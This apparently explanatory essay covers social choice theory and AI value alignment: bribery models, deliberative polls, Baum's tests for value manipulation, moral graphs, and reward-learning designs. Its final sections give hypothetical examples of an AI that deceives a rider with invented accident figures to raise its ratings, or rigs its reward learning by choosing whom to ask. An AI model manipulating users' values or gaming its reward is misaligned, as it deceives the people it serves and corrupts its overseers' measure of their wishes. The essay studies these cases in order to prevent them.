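Computer scientists who study voting have models in which an outsider changes other people's votes. In a bribery model, each voter has a price for changing their vote, and the question is whether someone with a given budget can make a chosen option win. In a more detailed version, each swap of two neighbouring options in a voter's ranking has a price.

Suppose five people each vote for their favourite of three options. Three favour A and two favour B, so a campaigner who wants B to win has to convert one of A's supporters. Each charges a fee for every swap of two neighbouring options in their ranking. Ann ranks A, B, C and charges £10 a swap. Bob ranks A, C, B and charges £6. Carl ranks A, B, C and charges £15. Bob charges the least per swap, but B has to climb two places in his ranking, which costs £12, so the cheapest plan is to pay Ann £10.

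The £10 could be a bribe or the cost of sending someone to Ann's house with a good argument. Researchers who read the prices the second way call the problem campaign management, but the mathematics is the same. By its measure, the ethics course and the disinformation campaign are equally good plans if they cost the same and change the same votes, and the disinformation campaign is better if inventing accident figures is cheaper than collecting them.

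For some voting rules, a computer can take impractically long to find the cheapest set of changes when there are many voters and options. This is weak protection, since a campaigner needs only a set of changes he can afford. The models are more useful for estimating how much it would cost to overturn a result. An AI's designers might worry about a default that someone could overturn for £10. Persuasive chatbots probably lower the cost of changing people's views. In the British experiments, a conversation with an AI raised agreement about twice as much as one with a professional canvasser, so an AI would have to reach only about half as many people to move the mean equally far, at least until the effects wore off.

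### Removing a majority cycle

Changing one person's mind can also fix a group result that makes no sense. Suppose three voters are choosing between coal (A), gas (B) and wind power (C).

| Voter | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Second | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Third | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Before the change, the group's preferences are an example of Condorcet's paradox, so if the group votes on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the winner. If it starts with coal against gas, coal wins and then loses to wind. If it starts with gas against wind, gas wins and then loses to coal. If it starts with coal against wind, wind wins and then loses to gas. Whoever sets the order, who might be a programmer in the case of an AI, can make any of the three win.

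Now someone points out to the third voter that gas is cleaner than coal. She wants wind power because it is clean, so she moves gas up to second place. Gas then beats both coal and wind by two to one, so it wins whatever order the votes are held in. The voters still have different favourites, but their preferences are now single-peaked. This means the options can be placed on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, with gas in the middle, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction.

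The cycle would also have disappeared if someone had lied to the third voter about coal. Someone could also bring the cycle back by persuading her to return to her old ranking. A coherent majority is useful to an AI that has to act on it, but it doesn't show that the persuader was honest.

### Deliberation and shared dimensions

In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003), John Dryzek and Christian List used this possibility to reconcile the two fields. They argued that discussion can create the conditions in which voting works, so theorems about the failures of voting are a reason for democracies to deliberate rather than a reason to give up on democracy.

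*Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) describes how this might happen. People first identify the dimension they disagree about, such as the trade-off between the economy and the environment. Then they agree on where each option lies on that dimension. Finally, each person picks a favourite position and ranks the options by their distance from it. This requires far less agreement than the unanimity some deliberative democrats had hoped for, since people can agree on the dimension and still disagree about which position on it is best.

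A common objection is that many issues have more than one dimension, but List replies that weaker conditions also prevent cycles. One, from the economist Amartya Sen, requires only that every set of three options include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. In the energy example, each option starts with one first place, one second and one last. After the third voter changes her mind, nobody ranks gas last, which meets Sen's condition.

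This may not matter much for an AI serving millions of people, because cycles may be rare anyway. Cycles are likely in theory if every possible ranking is equally common, but List notes that slight, systematic departures from that balance typically make the chance of a cycle shrink towards zero as the number of voters grows. The gain may be larger for small bodies, such as a citizens' council that writes an AI's constitution.

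### What happened in deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested the idea with deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend in small groups, with moderators who try not to steer them, and question panels of experts and policymakers. At the end they answer the interview questions again.

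The data came from nine polls on thirteen issues, ranging from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy. Between 132 and 343 people ranked the options on each issue. For each issue, List and colleagues looked for the line that fit the largest share of participants' rankings. In the energy example above, this share rises from two thirds to all. In the polls it rose by an average of 10 percentage points, but only on issues that had not already received a great deal of public attention.

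| Previous public attention | Number of issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 49% | +14 points |
| Some | 3 | 31% | +12 points |
| A great deal | 3 | 75% | −1 point |

The biggest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue. Organisers had half the participants discuss revenue sharing first and the other half the local airport. Each half changed its rankings on revenue sharing mostly while discussing that subject, which suggests that the discussions had more effect than anything people read or heard beforehand.

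Cycles were not a problem in these polls, though. On all thirteen issues, one option could already beat or tie with every other in a majority vote before anyone deliberated. Deliberation had a more visible effect on which option this was, changing it on eight of the thirteen issues. In one Texas poll, it changed from building wind or solar plants to conserving energy. An AI that followed the majority would have acted differently after the weekend on most of the issues.

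Some of the improvement may also come from people settling on a single favourite, because a person with two joint favourites does not have single-peaked preferences as List and colleagues define them. In the same Texas poll, the number of people with a single favourite rose from 149 to 224, out of 232. Among those people, the share whose rankings fitted the best line fell from 63 to 58 per cent. Across all thirteen issues, counting only people with a single favourite cuts the average rise from 10 points to about 5.

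Ties also matter in later work. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy used computer simulations of rational discussion and concluded that the standard view needs qualifying. Discussion tended to bring the simulated participants closer to *single-plateaued* preferences, in which a person may have several adjacent options tied as favourites.

### Conformity and framing

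Critics suspect that people in discussion groups conform instead of weighing reasons. *Deliberative Distortions*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, lists three effects that others have attributed to group discussion: members' views may become more alike, move towards the nearer extreme, or move towards the views of dominant members. The published version reports that the extent of these effects depends on how the discussion is designed.

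Simple conformity does not fit the thirteen issues well. If participants had just copied one another, they should have ended up with the same favourites, but on nine issues their first choices became more divided. According to List and colleagues, Jonathan Aldred, who commented on Dryzek and List's paper in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004), suggested that people might instead adopt ready-made rankings from political leaders. This would make their preferences more orderly without much thought.

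However, List and colleagues found that participants who did better on a factual quiz at the end had moved further towards a common line. On the issues with enough quiz questions, their average rise was 15 points, compared with 5 for the rest. We would expect this if learning caused the change. But the people who learned most from the organisers' briefings and experts may also have absorbed the most of the organisers' framing.

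The framing matters because, when preferences are single-peaked and three options lie on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. The middle option therefore wins every majority vote unless more than half of the voters have the same end as their favourite. An organiser can help gas win without praising it by getting people to think of energy as a choice between cheap and clean, which puts gas in the middle. If they thought instead about how steadily each source supplies power, wind might be at one end and gas and coal close together at the other, perhaps with coal in the middle.

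The Australian poll shows how such a change might look. Before the 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, participants ranked three kinds of head of state: a president elected by the people, a president appointed by parliament, and the Queen. At first, the elected president was in the middle of the best-fitting line and was the majority's choice. After the weekend, both were true of the appointed president. But each time, the winner was the favourite of more than half of those with a single first choice, so he would have won wherever he was on the line. We can't tell from the figures whether the new framing caused the change in people's favourites or resulted from it.

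Participants can also use discussion tactically, by misstating their views in order to influence other people's. List proved a theorem about this that resembles Gibbard and Satterthwaite's. He treats a discussion as a rule that turns everyone's initial rankings into their final ones, and sets five requirements:

- People may start with any rankings.
- Everyone ends with a coherent ranking.
- A unanimous group stays unanimous.
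- Each person's initial ranking at least sometimes affects her final one.
- People's final preference between two options depends only on how the group initially ranked those two.

The last requirement prevents tactical misstatement. With more than two options, the only kind of discussion that meets all five requirements is one in which nobody changes their mind. List thinks the last requirement is too strict, because hearing what others think of a third option can be a good reason to reconsider the first two. But dropping it may leave the discussion open to tactical misstatement.

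Discussion can improve each person's judgement while making the majority's worse. Condorcet showed that if voters are each more likely than not to be right about a factual question, and make their mistakes independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Suppose they all consult the same chatbot, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and believe it. Each voter is now more reliable, but the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, because everyone is wrong whenever the chatbot is. List describes this trade-off between reliability and independence for deliberation in general. The trade-off applies to facts such as accident rates, and to moral questions only if they have right answers.

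### Sampling the public

In the Australian poll, the share of participants whose first choice was an appointed president rose from 21 to 64 per cent. That is a very large $d$, but $p$ was tiny because only 343 people took part, out of an electorate of about 12 million. Their change of mind could have moved national opinion by roughly a thousandth of a percentage point. Voters rejected the proposal in the referendum.

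*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* considers how to bring in the people who were left out, for example through media coverage and advocates who repeat the participants' reasons. An AI's designers could instead treat the sample's final views as society's values, much as Frazier's council of 100 citizens would choose constitutions for everyone. Then $p$ is 1, because the briefings and discussions reach every person whose values count. A good briefing would have the greatest possible effect, but anyone using invented accident figures would have to deceive only a few hundred people instead of millions.

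## Telling good influence from bad by its result

Designers who use a small sample of people to represent society need a way to recognise bad influences on that sample. An influence is hard to judge by its method from outside, because much depends on what the lecturer or campaigner privately believes. Designers could instead judge it by whether it left people's values, or the process that combines them, better than before, but this requires a standard of "better".

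### Baum's three tests

Baum suggests that a manipulation may count as good or bad for any of three reasons:

- (A) The existing social choice process, if there is one, supports or opposes it.
- (B) It gives the process a better or worse specification of standing, measurement or aggregation.
- (C) It is good or bad according to an ethical theory other than social choice.

Baum works through only a few cases. The women's suffrage movement was good under (B) if a better rule on standing includes women as well as men. Stopping eligible people from voting is bad under (B), because nobody then measures or counts their values. Killing opponents is neutral under (B) if every living adult has standing, because the dead then have none. To condemn it, Baum needs either (C) or, where a society has outlawed killing through a social choice process, (A). In a dictatorship, where no such process produced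 the laws, he has only (C).

The table applies the tests to his other examples. The verdicts on killing and the verdict on suffrage under (B) are his, and the rest are my best guess at what the tests imply.

| Influence | (A) Existing process | (B) Better process | (C) Another ethical theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage movement | Bad until men voted for it | Good | Good on most theories |
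| Ethics course | Good where the state funds it | Unclear | Depends on the theory and the course |
| Disinformation | Bad only where the law forbids it | Unclear | Bad on many theories, but not all |
| Forced assimilation | Good where the law orders it | Unclear | Bad on most theories |
| Killing opponents | Bad where voters' laws forbid it | Neutral if only the living count | Bad on nearly all theories |

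Test (A) favours whoever already controls the process, though it looks easy to use and Baum says one need only consult the local laws. Male voters and their representatives refused women the vote for decades, so under (A) the suffrage movement was bad until it succeeded. For much of the twentieth century, Canadian law forced Indigenous children into schools meant to replace their culture, which was good under (A) even though many of their parents could not vote in federal elections. It also isn't obvious whose process counts. In the example of a country that kills its neighbour's population to capture an AI, the attackers' own voters might have approved of the war.

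Test (B) requires a theory of what makes a process better. For standing, Baum mentions two candidates from the philosophy of democracy. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who has to obey a decision, and the all-affected principle gives one to everyone it affects. On the country road, the default speed governs the riders' cars, but it also affects the residents beside the road. Including the residents, which lowers the median answer from 60 to 40 km/h, is an improvement under the all-affected principle but arguably a mistake under the all-subjected principle.

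Test (C) covers every remaining ethical theory, and the theories disagree about the test pair. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, might approve of the invented accident figures if slower cars saved lives and nobody found out. A follower of Kant would object to the lie whatever it achieved. If designers trusted one theory enough to judge every influence by it, they might wonder why the AI shouldn't follow that theory directly. They needn't go that far, though, because someone can be certain that murder is wrong and still be unsure about speed limits.

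Baum joins the three tests with "or" and doesn't rank them, so a suffrage campaigner in 1900 could be doing something bad under (A) and good under (B). He calls the tests a starting point and doesn't insist on their assumptions. (A) and (B) assume that a social choice process can be good in itself, and (C) assumes that something else can be.

### The ethics course under test (B)

Baum's main example of good influence is ethics teaching, but (B) doesn't clearly classify it as good or bad, which is awkward for him. An ethics course changes people's values rather than standing, measurement or aggregation. Disinformation and forced assimilation do the same, so (B) doesn't seem to distinguish the course from them.

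The course might still improve measurement, depending on what the designers are trying to measure. If they want to measure the values people hold now, the course didn't help with the second rider, who said 60 before it and 30 after it, because the survey was accurate both times.

Now suppose they want the values that people would hold at reflective equilibrium, which Baum lists as one defensible aim for measurement, but can only run a survey. Suppose also that the rider would settle on 30 km/h if he had heard all the facts and arguments. The survey was off by 30 km/h before the course and is exactly right afterwards, so the course now passes test (B). The disinformation campaign also passes, because it moved him to 30 km/h too.

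A defender of (B) could reply that the campaign's victim is not in reflective equilibrium, because his answer would change if he learned that the figures were false. This does distinguish him from the other rider, but the AI acts on their answers, which are the same. The campaign fails the test only if it leads him to an answer he wouldn't have reached by reflection, such as 10 km/h.

Third, the AI could predict people's equilibrium values directly, as in coherent extrapolated volition. A perfect prediction would be 30 whatever the rider had heard so far, so neither the course nor the campaign would make any difference.

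| What designers want | How they find it out | Course | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values people hold now | Survey | No verdict | No verdict |
| Values people would reach on reflection | Survey | Good | Good, by luck |
| Values people would reach on reflection | Perfect prediction | No effect | No effect |

So (B) supports ethics teaching only when designers want equilibrium values and can measure them only imperfectly. This may well be the usual situation. Baum seems to have something like it in mind when he complains that propaganda and forced assimilation may keep the world from progressing towards an "ethically sound reflective equilibrium". The phrase "ethically sound" suggests that a person could also reach an unsound equilibrium through reflection, as some people think David Benatar did when he concluded that humanity ought to die out. If so, reflection isn't the final standard,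 and designers need (C) to judge which equilibria are sound.

The same person may also have more than one possible equilibrium. A student who reads the utilitarians first might be permanently convinced by them, while her twin, who starts with Kant, might never be. If that can happen, a course helps to decide which values students are heading for, as well as bringing them closer to those values.

### Why society cannot supply the standard

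Baum argues that designers can't avoid such judgements by asking society which influences are good, for the same reason that they can't ask society who should have standing. A standard for manipulation helps determine what the aggregate values are, so deriving it from those values would be circular.

Suppose 100 people vote on whether a recent campaign was acceptable. Before it began, 45 of them would have said yes, and the campaign converted 10 more. If the designers count everyone's current views, 55 people approve, so the campaign was acceptable and it was right to count the converts' new views. If the designers count the converts' earlier views instead, only 45 approve, so the campaign was unacceptable and it was right to ignore the new views. The reasoning is circular because each way of counting produces a result that justifies counting that way.

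Baum connects this with what Mahendra Prasad, who has also written about social choice and AI, calls the "democratic imposition problem". The problem is that whoever designs a social choice process has to impose some values in doing so, yet must still keep the process legitimate.

Test (A) can be circular in this way, because it lets the process judge attempts to influence that same process. It can avoid the circle if the judging comes before the influence. Legislatures, for example, pass laws against bribing voters and apply them to later campaigns. But voters elected each legislature under earlier rules, after earlier campaigns had influenced them, and the first rules came from founders whom nobody elected. Somebody still has to impose the first standard, and for a new AI system that would be its designers.

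### Approval before and after

The person whose values change might be a better judge than society as a whole. She could give her opinion beforehand or afterwards.

Requiring people's approval beforehand protects them from unwanted influence, but it also blocks moral learning that they don't expect. If the second rider, who thinks 60 is the right speed, were asked to take a course that would leave him thinking it is 30, he would probably refuse, because he would expect the course to give him a false belief. He can't take into account arguments he hasn't heard yet. Thomas Clarkson wrote his essay on slavery to win a prize, and he might well have declined to write it in 1785 if someone had told him that the reading would take over his life.

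The rider might agree to something less specific, such as hearing the best arguments about road safety and following them wherever they lead. His consent would then cover conclusions he didn't expect. But he would have approved a procedure rather than a result, so the designers would again have to judge methods.

Judging an influence by whether people approve of it afterwards has the opposite fault, because successful brainwashing also wins approval. Its victims are glad of it, just as a student who has come to care about pigs may be glad she took the course. At the end of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the hero loves the dictator whose police tortured him. The more completely someone manipulates a victim into approving, the more easily the manipulation passes this test.

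| | She approves afterwards | She disapproves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| She approved beforehand | A course she chose and is glad of | A course she chose and regrets |
| She disapproved beforehand | Unexpected moral learning, or successful brainwashing | Failed brainwashing, or a lesson she resents |

Clarkson and Orwell's hero probably both belong in the bottom left cell, so both pass a test that requires approval only afterwards and fail one that requires it at both times.

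One way to separate good influence from bad is to tell people exactly what changed their minds and ask whether they still approve of the change. The second rider would probably withdraw his approval on learning that someone had invented the figures. *Full-Stack Alignment* similarly distinguishes changes that people would endorse "upon reflection and with further deliberation" from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. This test should catch most disinformation. It would miss brainwashing so thorough that the victim knows about it and is grateful, or a lie that the convert decides was in a good cause.

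### Manipulation as a threat to political equality

Asking each person whether she approves also overlooks how an influence affects relations between people. Christiano's *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* examines what happens to democracy when software filters what people see, uses data about them to steer their choices, or sends tailored political messages to small groups. He worries that such software can polarise an electorate, which harms public deliberation, and spread fake news, which wastes the knowledge that broad participation should bring to a democracy. It can also threaten political equality, because some people have the means to use such tools and the sophistication to resist them, while others are vulnerable to manipulation.

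Baum's review of research on better measurement cites this work as a theory of wrongful manipulation of values. The theory could supply some of what (B) lacks. The ethics course and the disinformation campaign both lower the default speed to 30, but the campaign also leaves voters knowing less about accidents than they think they do, and somebody gains influence by exploiting people who couldn't check his figures. A designer can count both effects as damage to the democratic process without deciding what the right speed is.

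Equality alone would be an odd standard for ethics teaching, though. University students are probably already harder to manipulate than most people. A course that made them even harder to manipulate, and also taught them to argue, could widen the gap that worries Christiano. By the same standard, propaganda would be harmless if everyone could produce it equally well and were equally likely to fall for it. The worry about fake news covers that case, so a democratic standard probably needs to address both inequality and fake news.

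### Asking whether people became wiser

None of these standards establishes whether the new values are better than the old ones. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked the public this question in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted to know which values people grow into. They object to averaging values or picking the most popular, because people's values change "productively" as they learn, and an average would discard that learning.

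They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three awkward requests to ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot then interviewed the participant about how ChatGPT should respond.

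The chatbot looked for values in a sense that comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, meaning criteria that people use in making choices and that aren't merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy is a value in this sense. The chatbot asked participants what they paid attention to in their own choices and summed up the answers on a "values card". After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 cards.

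Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one card to another. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person had become wiser. A new value counts as wiser in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one there, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other things that matter. In the homework case, participants thought that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity had become wiser, since both are meant to lead to a sense of achievement and curiosity does so better. Moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment only replaces one concern with a different one, so neither value counted as wiser than the other.

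When a majority agreed that a move was a gain, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages. In its usual form, the score of a value $v$ is

$$R(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{R(u)}{n_u}$$

where the sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n_u$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$. Suppose people think curiosity is wiser than discipline, and some third value is wiser than curiosity. Discipline scores 0.15, curiosity 0.28 and the third value 0.39. Curiosity and the third value have one arrow each, so counting arrows would make them equal, but PageRank passes on the support that curiosity has already won.

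Klingefjord and colleagues hoped this would bring out expertise without anyone appointing experts, and they found an example. Among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one topic.

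The same feature might make the graph easier to capture. In the small example, anyone who could get one more arrow accepted, from the third value to a fourth, would put the fourth on top with 0.48. Five hundred people each judged three stories, giving 1,500 judgements. These were spread over at least 100 pairs, so the average pair had at most 15 judges, and eight of them might have been enough to create an arrow.

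### What the participants endorsed

Nearly all participants ended up with a card, and 89 per cent said that the process represented them well. After seeing their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, 89 per cent also thought their value had been placed fairly.

An appendix describes this second result differently. In that version, 89 per cent of the people whose value had lost to a wiser one endorsed the winner over their own. Only this version would show that people recognise a gain in wisdom over their own values, because a defeated candidate can think that an election was fair without thinking that the better candidate won.

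Participants might also have agreed to less than it seems. In a published interview, a woman wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", on which ChatGPT would help users follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own faith. After the chatbot told her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, she accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians".

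The card went into the shared graph anyway, in a branch whose winner, "Faith-anchored personal growth", stresses a person's own relationship with her faith and her own conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present the case as evidence that their method finds what people care about beneath their slogans. It could equally be an example of careless measurement, in which an inaccurate assurance helped produce the result.

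GPT-4's stories are a bigger problem. The researchers designed them to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they admit that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. The judgements were consistent, with only one small loop in the whole graph, but some of that consistency may have come from GPT-4. The researchers could check this by giving half the participants an equally well-told story in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline. If those participants called that move a gain in wisdom too, the arrows would mostly reflect how well the stories were told.

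Nobody in the trial was trying to manipulate it, either. The researchers cite as evidence of robustness that people who began with slogans were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else, and leave malicious participants for later work. Their method wouldn't separate the test pair in any case, because it compares a person's earlier value with her current one. The result is the same for the rider's change from 60 to 30 whether an honest course or invented figures caused it.

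*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by the same three researchers and many others, places the moral graph in a larger family of "thick models of value". These models restrict what can count as a value, for example by requiring that it connect with real practices or improve on an earlier value. The person who holds the value, or her moral community, judges whether it is an improvement. Someone torn between honesty and tact might see respect for the people she talks to as an improvement, because it explains when each should come first.

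Thicker models of value are meant to distinguish moral progress from mere change. A list of preferences before and after the abolition of slavery shows only that people stopped accepting it, while a thicker model would include the general principles that justified the change. But the paper retells the 2024 trial as its main worked example and says that thick models are still mostly theoretical. It leaves open how to tell whether an AI that helps someone think about her values is giving her real moral help or subtly manipulating her.

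### Whether anyone may rank citizens' values

Any standard for comparing values lets somebody judge some citizens' values to be better than others'. Many liberals think that no official may do this. They argue that people disagree about how to live, and that a government that promotes some answers over others fails to treat those who disagree as equals. Democracies count the votes of people who believed a lie along with everyone else's, without checking whether they became wiser during the campaign. The same objection applies to the designers of a powerful AI, whom nobody elected.

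Supporters of thick models reply that the models restrict only the form of a value, not its content, as a grammar restricts sentences without deciding what people say. The woman who objected to helping Muslims and Buddhists follow their faiths might not be convinced. She thought that one religion was true, and her card ended up below a card about personal conscience. Believers who put obedience before conscience would reasonably call that a ranking, though it was made by other participants rather than officials.

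The stronger reply is that a whole society can be morally wrong. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, ask how technology should be designed when that happens, and whether societies can find their own blind spots before building them into AI. They also deny that designers can stay neutral, because any technology used on a large scale makes some outcomes more likely than others. An AI that followed British opinion in 1750 would have helped run the slave trade, and its designers could not have excused themselves by saying they hadn't ranked anyone's values.

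Gabriel and Ghazavi point to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who thinks certain institutions and social practices make systematic moral error less likely. He calls the study of them "social moral epistemology". On this approach, we judge institutions rather than values. An official who protects open debate and punishes people for inventing accident figures doesn't have to say what the right speed is, or whose religion is true. She only has to think that people are more likely to notice their mistakes when they can hear objections and check facts.

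That claim is smaller but not neutral, because parents who believe that a university education destroys faith will not agree that ethics courses reduce moral error. The reply also assumes that moral error exists, which some philosophers deny, as Gabriel and Ghazavi acknowledge. But the same institutions also correct factual errors, which is some reason to protect them either way.

"Society as a whole" is often an exaggeration, too. Enslaved people knew that slavery was wrong without reading Clarkson's essay, and many women thought they should have the vote before men agreed. In both cases the error was worst among the people who already had standing. Widening standing, the clearest use of Baum's test (B), would have corrected some of the error without anyone having to rank values. It would not help so easily with the pigs in the example of the lecturer's class, because pigs can't answer a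 survey and somebody would have to decide their answers for them.

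## AI designs that try to block influence on the values they follow

Judging an influence by its method or its result requires someone to make a hard decision. AI safety researchers have proposed designs that seem to avoid this decision and amount to technical versions of a ban on manipulation. The AI either ignores changes in people's values or gains nothing by causing them.

Most of these designs guard against a different threat from the one Baum describes, though. In his examples, outsiders change people's values and the AI then acts on the new ones. The engineers worry more that the AI itself will change the values of the people it serves to get a better score. In the country road example, a campaigner might invent accident figures, but so might the AI that sets the default speed, if it also talks to the riders. A design that stops the AI from doing this can still leave the AI open to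 the campaigner's influence.

### Freezing values at a date

The simplest design measures people's values once and sticks to the answer. Carroll and colleagues write $\theta$ for a person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and moods as well as values, and $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ for the score that someone in that state of mind would give an action $a$ that turns situation $s$ into $s'$. A frozen AI maximises the expected value of

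$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $\theta_0$ is the state of mind at the start and $H$ is the number of steps the AI plans for. For a society, $R_{\theta_0}$ would stand for its aggregate values on the chosen date.

In the country road example, a freeze holds the default speed at 40 km/h if the designers measure values before the ethics course or the disinformation campaign, and at 30 km/h if they measure the day after. The freeze treats the course and the campaign differently only if the measurement falls between them, and it could just as easily preserve the campaign's influence and exclude the course's.

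A single measurement also contains a good deal of noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and included the same six pairs in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Over a large population, random changes would mostly cancel out. But some participants seemed to change how they decided, for example by considering fewer facts about the patients, and a freeze might fix people's values partway through such a change.

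Carroll and colleagues doubt that measuring people's values again every year would be enough, because the AI may have kept people from changing. Bob, their imaginary conspiracy theorist, will ask for more conspiracy theories each time the AI checks, since it has been showing them to him all year.

An AI that stays fixed on people's original values can even push them away from those values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. An AI that follows this ambition urges him on. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps urging him on because it still follows his original ambition.

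### Learning values that the AI cannot steer

An AI that keeps learning avoids this, but it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and who will adopt whichever career the first parent she asks recommends. Success as a banker is easier, so it scores 10, while success as a doctor scores 1. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she does best by asking her mother. She would do so even if asking her mother lowered her score by a point, since 9 is still more than 1, although losing the point makes that choice worse by the standards of either career.

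The child has picked her values by picking whom to ask. An AI that could decide whether to survey the riders or the residents could pick its values in the same way.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. Let $h$ be a full history of what the AI did and saw, and $e(h)$ the average of the scoring rules that the AI considers possible after $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, at every stage,

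$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

comes out the same for every policy $\pi$ the AI could follow. The AI may still learn a lot, but it can't tilt what it expects to learn.

Unriggability is too weak a condition. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to want the other side to win instead. Either way, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will want white to win and a 50 per cent chance that it will want black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI does better by swapping, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

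The stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right scoring rule is a fact about the world, which the AI can discover but not change. If $\mu$ stands for a way the world might be, the probability of a scoring rule $R$ after a history $h$ has to take the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The history appears only in the second factor, as evidence about which world the AI is in. The child's process meets this condition if her parents are certain to agree, because then asking either one just tells her what both think.

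In a simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", an agent with a riggable process never asked them. Without an answer, it gave itself half the banker's reward, so it went for the money and expected 4.9 points. By the doctor's standard, it earned −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the options with an envelope containing the AI's instructions. If the AI must follow what somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence the instructions, so the values it follows are again frozen. If it must follow what the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the instructions itself. In the third version, it must follow what the envelope would have contained an hour from now if nobody had turned the AI on. It can still put its own instructions in the envelope, but they are no evidence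 of what would otherwise have been there.

In the country road example, the third version would use the median answer that people would have given next year if there had been no AI. This is better than freezing the answer, because ordinary changes of mind still count. But the AI would treat a course or a campaign run by other people as part of the background. If both would have happened without the AI, both lower the default speed to 30.

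Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss one exception. Somebody who spreads false accident figures only to slow down the AI's cars would have had no reason to do it in a world without the AI. The median in that world would have stayed at 40, so his campaign fails. An ethics course that a university has taught for years would have happened anyway, so it still counts. But this difference depends on the influencer's motive. A campaigner who also wanted a lower legal speed limit would have spread the false figures anyway, so he would still influence the AI. A charity's honest course would have no effect on the AI if the charity taught it only to improve the AI. Designers who choose this baseline are deciding that influence aimed at the AI deserves less weight than influence with other aims.

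The baseline also requires the AI to work out what would have happened in a world nobody can observe, which gets harder every year the AI runs. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. Yet companies want to make such modifications, as OpenAI did when it changed its Model Spec after consulting the public.

### Removing the AI's reason to persuade

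The danger from the AI itself comes from how designers score it. Suppose roadworks limit a car to 40 km/h, and a rider who wants to go 60 km/h rates each trip 4 out of 10. The AI's score is the sum of his ratings over ten trips. If it leaves his opinions alone, it scores 40 points. If it spends the first trip telling him false accident figures, he rates that trip 0, but afterwards he wants to go 40 km/h and rates the other nine trips 10 each, for a total of 90 points.

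The AI could also persuade him honestly, which might take three unpleasant trips instead of one.

| What the AI does | His actual ratings | Ratings if he still wanted 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves his opinions alone | 40 | 40 |
| Tells him invented figures | 90 | 36 |
| Teaches him honestly | 70 | 28 |

The first way of scoring rewards persuasion, and it rewards lying most because lying is quicker. The designers could not detect either from the ratings. According to *Constructive Alignment*, we cannot tell from satisfied preferences whether systems respect human agency or "achieve compliance by shaping what humans come to want".

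The last column shows the remedy that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's political beliefs are one of their examples. An AI has an incentive to control something delicate, $Z$, if its action $A$ can affect its score $U$ by way of $Z$:

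$$A \rightarrow Z \rightarrow U$$

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) expresses the same idea as a question. If the AI could choose its effect on $Z$ separately from all its other effects, would that choice affect its score? In the first column it would, because the AI scores higher whenever the rider becomes easier to please.

Farquhar and colleagues leave the world as it is and cut that path out of the score. The AI picks the action $a$ that maximises the expected value of

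$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

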